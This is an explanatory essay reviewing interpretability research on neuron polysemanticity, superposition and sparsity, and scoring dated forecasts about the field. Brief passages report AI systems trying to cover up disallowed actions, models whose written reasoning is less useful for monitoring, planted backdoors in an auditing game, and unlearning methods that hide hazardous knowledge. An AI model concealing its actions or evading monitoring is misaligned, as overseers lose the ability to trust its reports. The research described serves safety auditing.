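Some results on image networks still count against using neurons to explain them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components explained the network more completely and were easier for people to interpret. This is consistent with *Network Dissection*, which had compared AlexNet's neurons only with random directions. However, AlexNet dates from 2012, and Cammarata argues that newer architectures are cleaner.

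### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect something close to what it already detects, then extends from there to something else. In a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

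Cammarata describes superposition as a network putting features in the same neuron because they don't interfere, when many other combinations would have worked as well, so knowing which features share a neuron reveals almost nothing. If neurons instead grow by small extensions, each addition has a reason, and researchers can look for it by following the neuron through training. Cammarata followed the least legible neurons he could find in the original InceptionV1 architecture and reports that they had expanded to respond to things close to what they already responded to.

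The weakness of this explanation is that a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" could invent a link even if none existed, so researchers have to observe the intermediate steps. Even a real chain leaves part of the 2020 problem unsolved, because the weight from this neuron to a later one still applies to both "iy" and "do it yourself", and a researcher has to work out which of them the later neuron uses.

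The essay's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Each neuron in such a model computes two sums of its inputs, puts one through SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

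The 90% refers to poles, so it doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have one meaning. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have a single main job in 81% of neurons, and those neurons could still have two jobs, one for each sign. When Bills, Cammarata and colleagues reported 1.7% for GPT-2 in 2023, they were counting whole neurons whose explanations captured more than half of the variation in their activations. Better tools and models probably account for part of the increase from 1.7% to 90%, but so does the change in what researchers counted.

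Cammarata warns that the number depends on the cutoff for weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool had also assigned unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, and so missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

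Other researchers disagreed about how significant this is. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's, because researchers could label most neurons and still not know what they compute together.

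### Switching off the weakest 92%

In November, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the rest to zero. They did not alter the shared expert, which runs on every token. Removing these 92.2% of activations raised the loss by 2.9%.

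This bears on a worry from the SoLU experiments of 2022, that networks might keep features in weak activations, which researchers tend not to examine. If most of the model's knowledge were there, removing those activations should have raised the loss much more. But Greenblatt's argument about small increases in loss also applies here. For a model with a loss of 2 and a crude baseline with a loss of 7, a rise of 2.9% preserves 98.8% of the model's advantage over the baseline. This is just short of the 99% that Greenblatt thought necessary, and it assumes that people understand every remaining neuron perfectly.

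Tigges and colleagues studied what the strong activations do by tracing which parts of the model drive a neuron on a given input and which parts use its output. They then grouped similar traces into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado". They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

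They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model given a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. A model also used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. Where activations were strong, replacing the neuron's activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that such a replacement could repair. Models could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

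The 95% is the least impressive of these results because random text rarely contains near misses, a weakness that Huang and colleagues had pointed out in 2023. A vague description makes it harder to write text that breaks the corpus record. The repair test is the most relevant because it measures how much of the neuron's effect on the model the description captures. However, it covers only the strong activations, and even for those, about a quarter of the repairable damage remains.

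### What a neuron adds

Whatever activates an MLP neuron, its only effect is to add a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John". The two topics look unrelated without the shared name, which an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention.

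They read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic had introduced that summer. The lens averages the effects of small changes over many positions in text to estimate which words a vector inside the model will make more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in language models rarely add something irrelevant along with something useful. They should do so often if language models computed like the absolute-value networks of 2022, in which a neuron could help with one feature while interfering with another.

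The result depends on the lens, however. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the J-lens's average, and described an improved version that mostly discards them. Contributions that the lens can't turn into words may also go uncounted.

Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections to interpreting models through their neurons. The first was that each layer might use its own code. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The second was that models spread each fact over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong does usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This resembles the compositional code for coloured shapes.

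A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compared neurons with trained tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had done worse than trained classifiers in much the same way. At steering, neurons roughly matched trained methods. They helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

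### When are two things one concept?

Researchers can measure the size of a circuit or the loss after an ablation without defining a concept, and others who repeat those measurements should get the same results. But the figures of 90% of poles with one main function and 1% of cases with two unrelated concepts depend on someone's judgment about which things belong together.

The number of meanings a neuron has depends on how we count them. The "John" neuron has one meaning if we judge by its output and at least two if we judge by its inputs. The neuron from *Zoom In* has one if we group its inputs by shape and two if we group them by object. The Colorado neuron has one if we ignore rare modes. A phrase with the same meaning in two languages can count once or twice. All of these choices are defensible, and together they could greatly change the percentage of neurons counted as having a single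 meaning.

The right choice depends on the purpose. The neuron's output is enough for someone who wants to know why a model wrote "John", but the neuron can't serve as an alarm for password cracking, because the Gospels would also set it off. Cammarata thinks the exact count matters little and the reason things share a neuron matters more. That seems right for the dispute about superposition, which is about whether the groupings are arbitrary, but it is less helpful to someone who has to read a particular weight.

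A control would make the percentages easier to trust. Researchers could mix the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons and ask the same judge whether the mixture has a single function. If the judge often found one, the 90% figure would be too high. Partly randomised SAEs exposed a similar weakness in dictionary scores.

### More neurons in bigger models

Most of Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total.

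| Family | Sizes in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The post's title overstates what this shows, because every neuron could have a clear function even if a model needed 286,000 of them for one token. But a count that high is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain a whole prediction, since reading the neurons behind one token would take 33 days at ten seconds per neuron. AI agents can read them faster, but somebody still has to combine the results, which is the problem Olah called zooming out.

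inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% looks smaller than it should because it leaves out the shared expert. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Choosing the strongest neurons from all of them together brings this down to 12%.

Their objection about routing is that it can make neurons look more selective than they are. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router decides which experts process each token, so each neuron receives only some of the text. If an expert mostly gets tokens of one kind, its neurons' strongest activations will fall on a few distinct tokens, however broadly those neurons might respond to other text. In two such models, the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard way of grouping similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent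 selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

Another criticism concerned the text the results came from. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that safety researchers need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, odd tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

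The percentages for language models could fall on such inputs, much as the movement neurons Fetz described in 1992 lost their simple meanings in new situations. Researchers can easily check this, because they already have the descriptions and need only test them on more unusual text.

### Compression in the stream, not in the neurons

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the claim that neurons are polysemantic is separate from the claim that models use superposition. Evidence about MLP neurons therefore doesn't settle how the residual stream stores features, and even monosemantic neurons would not rule out superposition there.

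Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position in the dispute over superposition. Linsefors expects well-trained models near full capacity to compress features into almost perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not to compress features in their MLP neurons.

One reason is that the stream has much less space than the MLP layers. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so a model with 32 layers has 128 neurons for each dimension. Every layer has to communicate through the same stream, which makes compression far more valuable there. Another reason is that superposition creates interference wherever it occurs, and having it everywhere would create too much. A network could use extra neurons to correct the errors, as the absolute-value network did, but Linsefors thinks this would probably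 take more neurons than superposition saves. The last reason is that VPD, the parameter-decomposition method, found fewer active components in MLP layers than those layers have neurons. One would expect more components if the layers packed in more computations than neurons.

This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. It explains why neurons look fairly clean while residual stream coordinates don't, and why Arora and colleagues got such different results from activations and outputs. It also fits the interference weights that Turner and colleagues reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, since these arise in the narrow stream.

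Linsefors's argument is weakest on computation. Elhage and colleagues had shown in 2022 that neurons in a toy model, an absolute-value network, can compute in superposition, so Linsefors has to explain why neurons in real models don't. A later toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but it probably doesn't compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to a noisy residual stream that mixed the inputs, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. This finding doesn't undermine the result from the absolute-value network.

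Models also seem to know more facts than they have neurons, which used to be an argument for superposition among neurons. But a compositional code, in which each fact uses a different combination of meaningful neurons, could also explain this. Shone and Dunlap's work gives some evidence for such a code, although it doesn't show how many facts the code can hold.

### Two predictions from 2022

Elhage and colleagues had predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than dense ones, but the data from 2026 are inconclusive. Cammarata found that the two kinds of model had roughly similarly clean neurons. In the tests by inneratom-ai, Goodfire's model needed 12% of its active neurons and the largest Gemma 3 needed 21.5%, but these models differ in much more than their experts. Routing can make neurons look cleaner in a measurement, but it can also reduce the number of meanings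 a neuron actually has in use, for example if the router never sends it any text about cars.

There is also no accepted way to measure superposition directly. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes counting a model's effective features from SAE activations, but faults in the SAE's dictionary, including split and absorbed features, will carry over into the count.

The other prediction, that a neuron's strongest activations would indicate one feature more clearly than its weak ones, has held up. Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they could describe it. Cammarata also found that weak activations add to the list of things a neuron responds to.

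The reason may be different from the one Elhage and colleagues had in mind, which was that a neuron also has small weights for other, possibly unrelated features. The weak activations in Cammarata's examples are related to the main subject, as steam engines are to the Titanic, so they don't suggest a mixture of unrelated features. But the SoLU neuron for "left" and "right" has many unrelated weak activations, which do suggest one. To find out which case is typical, researchers would have to sample weak activations at random from many neurons and have people judge them without knowing which neuron they came from.

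## How dated forecasts about interpretability have fared

Most people who declared an obstacle didn't say when it would be overcome or how likely that was. A few researchers, company leaders and bettors gave a date, a condition or a probability. Several of their forecasts are badly worded, but most of those that have come due were too optimistic about interpretability. By contrast, over the past 18 months, most people who forecast AI capabilities underestimated them.

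### Harder to read, then easier

In November 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that it was his own interpretation of those views. Olah expected the difficulty of interpreting a model to depend on its capability. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. More capable models are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled versions. Concepts become crisper as capability increases further, and Olah gave the example that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. He thought this trend would continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people.

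Rohin Shah had independently made a guess much like Olah's. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional*, Shah expected the shift towards alien concepts to come later than Olah did, and thought that systems ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts people understand.

The evidence on this curve is mixed. In 2023, OpenAI's automated explanations of neurons scored worse on larger language models, and SoLU helped least in the largest model Anthropic tried. But Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 was far cleaner than the original. That result fits the curve better than it fits Olah's explanation for it, a lack of capacity, because the retrained network had no more neurons than the original.

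A bigger problem is that nobody said what the vertical axis measures. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models use a smaller share of their neurons for each token but many more neurons in total. Larger models may be easier to interpret if that means each neuron has a clearer function, but they are much harder to interpret if it means a person can explain one prediction in a reasonable time.

Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency* lets people bet play money on whether anyone will find a pattern inside a language model that AI and cognitive science would not have recognised in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, judges the answer himself. Finding where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France doesn't count, because programmers could write that fact down long before 2006, and neither does finding a standard statistical algorithm. Yudkowsky wants part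 of what lets these models hold a conversation or invent a joke, which no earlier program could do.

The market price was 26% in May 2026. Anthropic's "global workspace" finding that July seems unlikely to settle the question, since cognitive scientists proposed a global workspace in the 1980s. A "no" would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that models contain nothing unfamiliar or that researchers mostly recognise what they already have a name for.

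### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, who had long complained that interpretability tools were not useful to engineers, predicted what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* records the list. He gave 99% to people finding the features coherent, 95% to experiments that turn hand-picked features up or down, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task. He gave the other seven items between 5% and 25%. Most would have shown that SAEs could do a practical job, such as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour (25%) or flagging abnormal inputs (15%).

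*Scaling Monosemanticity* came out sixteen days later and did the first three things and none of the other seven. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper wrote that it had "underperformed my expectations", and worried that the research might be better explained by "safety washing" than by practical safety work. His scoring rule gave the paper 1 − p points for doing something he had predicted with probability p, and took away p points for not doing it. The total is the number of items achieved minus the number he expected:

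3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

This grades the paper and is a poor measure of how good the forecasts were. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and perfect forecasts score 0. Casper's ten predictions score 0.022, which is very good, although the three items he thought likely were easy to predict.

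The same numbers make the disappointment look a bit overdone. If the seven unlikely items were independent, the chance that none of them would happen was

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33.

Casper's own estimates implied about a one-in-three chance that a paper would have none of them. His stronger evidence came later, when the Manifold question resolved "no". The question was whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025 in a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. Its creator presumed they hadn't and allowed a few days for objections.

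Casper's more hopeful forecast fared worse. Later in 2024, Nanda opened a prediction market on whether SAEs, or a similar method, would beat simpler methods at a practical task within a year. Casper thought the market's 63% was too low. Most comparisons published over the following months went against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, found that simple baselines matched SAEs even at spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, where SAEs had at first looked promising.

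### Counting problems and dollars

In December 2022 Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. On Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), people bet on what share of them would have existing work by the start of 2025. Twelve problems did when the market opened in July 2023. In September 2024 the market's forecast was 23%, but the final figure was 14%, or about 28 problems. Only eight people traded. The count depended on someone entering new work in a public table, so the true share may have been higher.

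*Will OpenAI release weights to a model designed to be easily interpretable*, a Manifold question on whether OpenAI would share such a language model with an alignment organisation by the end of 2024, resolved "no". OpenAI described its weight-sparse transformers eleven months after the deadline, which suggests that people who bet on "yes" had the right idea but expected it too soon.

Two Manifold questions about whether companies will pay for interpretability are still open. In September 2024, *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* showed a 57% chance that, by the end of 2027, someone would deliberately train a model costing over $30 million to be more interpretable. *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* covers revenue from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, and the median bet is between $10 million and $100 million. That measure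 is less objective than it sounds because the question's creator will estimate the revenue personally. A company could also earn a lot from tools that explain very little.

### The 2027 target

The best-known dated statement comes from Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he bet "strongly in favor" of interpretability becoming a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He described this scan as having a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, which is hard to distinguish from reliably detecting most problems. The 2027 date is therefore best read as a target and the later range as the forecast.

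Anthropic had not reached the target in early December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the past year the team had moved from its long-term goal of fully understanding models towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months. Recent cyber incidents had led the team to put a lot of effort into working out, after the event, what a model had been "thinking" when it misbehaved. The team would have less need for this forensic work if it could already detect most problems reliably. Lindsey also wrote that techniques for monitoring a model's activations still need improving, evaluating and deploying.

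"By 2027" could mean the start of that year or the end, so it is unclear whether the deadline has nearly passed. "Most" is a harder problem, because knowing that a tool finds most of a model's problems requires knowing how many there are, including those nobody has found. Researchers can get around this by planting problems themselves. Hubinger's 2019 post describes an "auditing game" at OpenAI, where Olah then worked. One researcher modified an image network, for instance so that it classified pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to find the modification using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Progress toward the 2027 target could be measured as the share of a hundred hidden modifications that are found, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

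Anthropic has written a better goal for a different kind of safety research, because it specified the comparison in advance, although it still judged the result itself. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the company's February 2026 goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme together. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic stated moderate confidence, noted that progress on a research problem "may be hard to predict", and met the goal in October.

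Other insiders disagree about whether anyone will ever fully understand a model. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* reports that Eric Ho, the founder of Goodfire, predicts people will fully decode neural networks by 2028. In 2025 Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

| Who | When | Forecast or target | By when | Result by December 2026 |
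|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah, relayed by Hubinger | November 2019 | Models get harder, then easier to interpret, up to about human level | No date | Mixed evidence, no agreed measure |
| Casper | May 2024 | Ten items, of which he expected 3.74 | Anthropic's next SAE paper | Three happened |
| Casper | Later in 2024 | SAEs beat simpler methods at a practical task (over 63%) | Within a year | Most comparisons went against SAEs |
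| Manifold | September 2024 | 23% of Nanda's 200 problems have existing work | Start of 2025 | 14% |
| Manifold | September 2024 | A costly model trained to be more interpretable (57%) | End of 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | April 2025 | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems (target) | 2027 | Not reached |
| Amodei | April 2025 | A dependable "MRI for AI" (strong bet) | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
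| Ho | 2025 | Neural networks fully decoded | 2028 | Open, and very far off |
| Manifold | May 2026 | A pattern in a language model unfamiliar to the science of 2006 (26%) | End of 2026 | Open |

### Why the scores are soft

Some warnings could not be proved wrong. In 2023 Olah said that interpretability's value for safety would depend on solving superposition. To refute this, interpretability would have to make AI safer while superposition remained unsolved, but anyone could then reply that researchers had evidently solved it well enough. If the field failed, the warning would seem correct. A forecast of success can have the same defect. As a commenter pointed out, Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* resolves "yes" once researchers agree that they understand GPT-2, and otherwise stays open. The 33% it showed in April 2026 is therefore not the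 probability of success by any particular date.

The people who gave a warning also often decide when it no longer applies. In May 2023 Anthropic's team proposed an information test. By October the test had shown no compelling turning point in real data, but Olah still called superposition primarily an engineering problem. Other evidence may have justified that view, but the test the team had chosen in advance played no part in it. Not all self-assessments are favorable. Google DeepMind's team, for example, published results that counted against its own SAEs.

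Definitions change between a forecast and its assessment, sometimes within a single page. The market on Nanda's list has "solved" in its title, but its rule counts a problem as soon as anyone has worked on it. Quoting the 14% as the share of problems solved would therefore overstate the progress, perhaps by a lot. The Sequoia page credits Goodfire with disentangling superposition, which it describes as single neurons coding several concepts. About a year later Cammarata, at Goodfire, argued that most neurons had never coded several concepts.

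Deadlines can also be poorly defined. After scoring his first list, Casper made eight predictions about the "next" SAE paper from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, objected that the outcome would depend on how a team divided its work into papers. He argued that a group with one good result would probably publish it alone, leaving the other seven predictions unfulfilled, and recommended using calendar dates instead.

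The hardest distortion to correct is that few papers describe the obstacles that ended a line of work. The public knows about Anthropic's failed attempt to train models without superposition mainly because Bricken and colleagues described it in a paper about the method that worked. A group that gave up and found nothing else to publish would have left no such account. Obstacles that somebody later overcame, or at least argued about, are easier to find than those that ended the work, so a list compiled from publications will make obstacles look weaker than they are.

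Many statements about the future of interpretability contain no dated prediction that could turn out to be wrong. *Returning to ARC*, by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, calls the search for mechanistic explanations of networks "an ambitious bet" without giving odds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes researchers who gave up hope of one true technique and a field that is now starting to feel exciting again. Such attitudes still affect who joins the field and who funds it.

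### What forecasters got wrong about AI

Forecasts about AI's abilities are much easier to score than forecasts about interpretability. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with the results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

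Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. He thinks he went wrong partly by assuming that the faster progress since 2024 might slow down again. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

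People have underestimated AI progress since 2025, but earlier forecasts were not consistently too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025; the actual figure was 40.7%. The clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older survey in which 352 AI scientists dated 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

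Todd's rule for company leaders comes from forecasts of what AI can do, and there are reasons to doubt that it carries over to interpretability. If it does, stretching the 32 months between Amodei's essay and the end of 2027 by up to a factor of three gives a date between the end of 2027 and the spring of 2033, which overlaps with Amodei's own longer range.

A capability benchmark has known answers, so a company can spend money on raising the score and see at once whether it worked. Interpretability has few such measures, and some of them proved unreliable. Partly random sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for example, scored nearly as well as trained ones. The field moved quickly when it had a measure that fell predictably with more computing power. Anthropic trained SAEs on a commercial model less than two years after Conjecture had worried about the cost. Pessimists were therefore wrong about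 whether SAEs could be scaled, though optimists had also misjudged what they would be useful for.

Interpretability also has to explain each new model, whereas FrontierMath stays the same as models improve. More capable models can even be harder to understand than their predecessors. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's reasoning was the easiest way to find out what it was doing. If it stops working, interpretability research will have to explain more just to maintain the current level of understanding.

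### If the agents do the interpreting

Progress in capabilities helps interpretability in one direct way, because AI agents can now run the experiments. They write descriptions of neurons and trace circuits. Anthropic has given auditing agents a tool that turns activations into ordinary language. Agents with this tool found the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour more effectively than agents without it, and they didn't need the data that had caused the problem. The human teams that succeeded in Anthropic's 2025 exercise had used such data.

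Using agents removes much of the labour problem. A thousand agents working at a person's pace could read the neurons behind one token of the largest Gemma 3 model in 48 minutes instead of 33 days. Forecasts that assume researchers will keep doing this by hand probably underestimate the speed of progress, and Todd's review is a good reason not to assume that agents will lack the skill.

Labour was only part of the difficulty, though. Agents can't settle how many meanings a neuron has if people haven't agreed on what counts as one meaning, and producing more descriptions doesn't help if they rest on a bad criterion. The agents also have to be trustworthy. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, which is a concern if a similar system is to report on its successor. Planted faults help here too, provided the agents can't tell them from natural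 ones.

Hubinger anticipated some of this. He thought the last part of Olah's curve, where concepts become alien, depended on humans working unaided, and that with AI help interpretability might level off or keep rising. That now looks more plausible than it did in 2019, at least for tasks where somebody can check the answer. AI help improves the odds of Amodei's scan more than the odds of Ho's full decoding, because people can test a scan on faults they have planted, while nobody has said how to recognise a fully decoded network.
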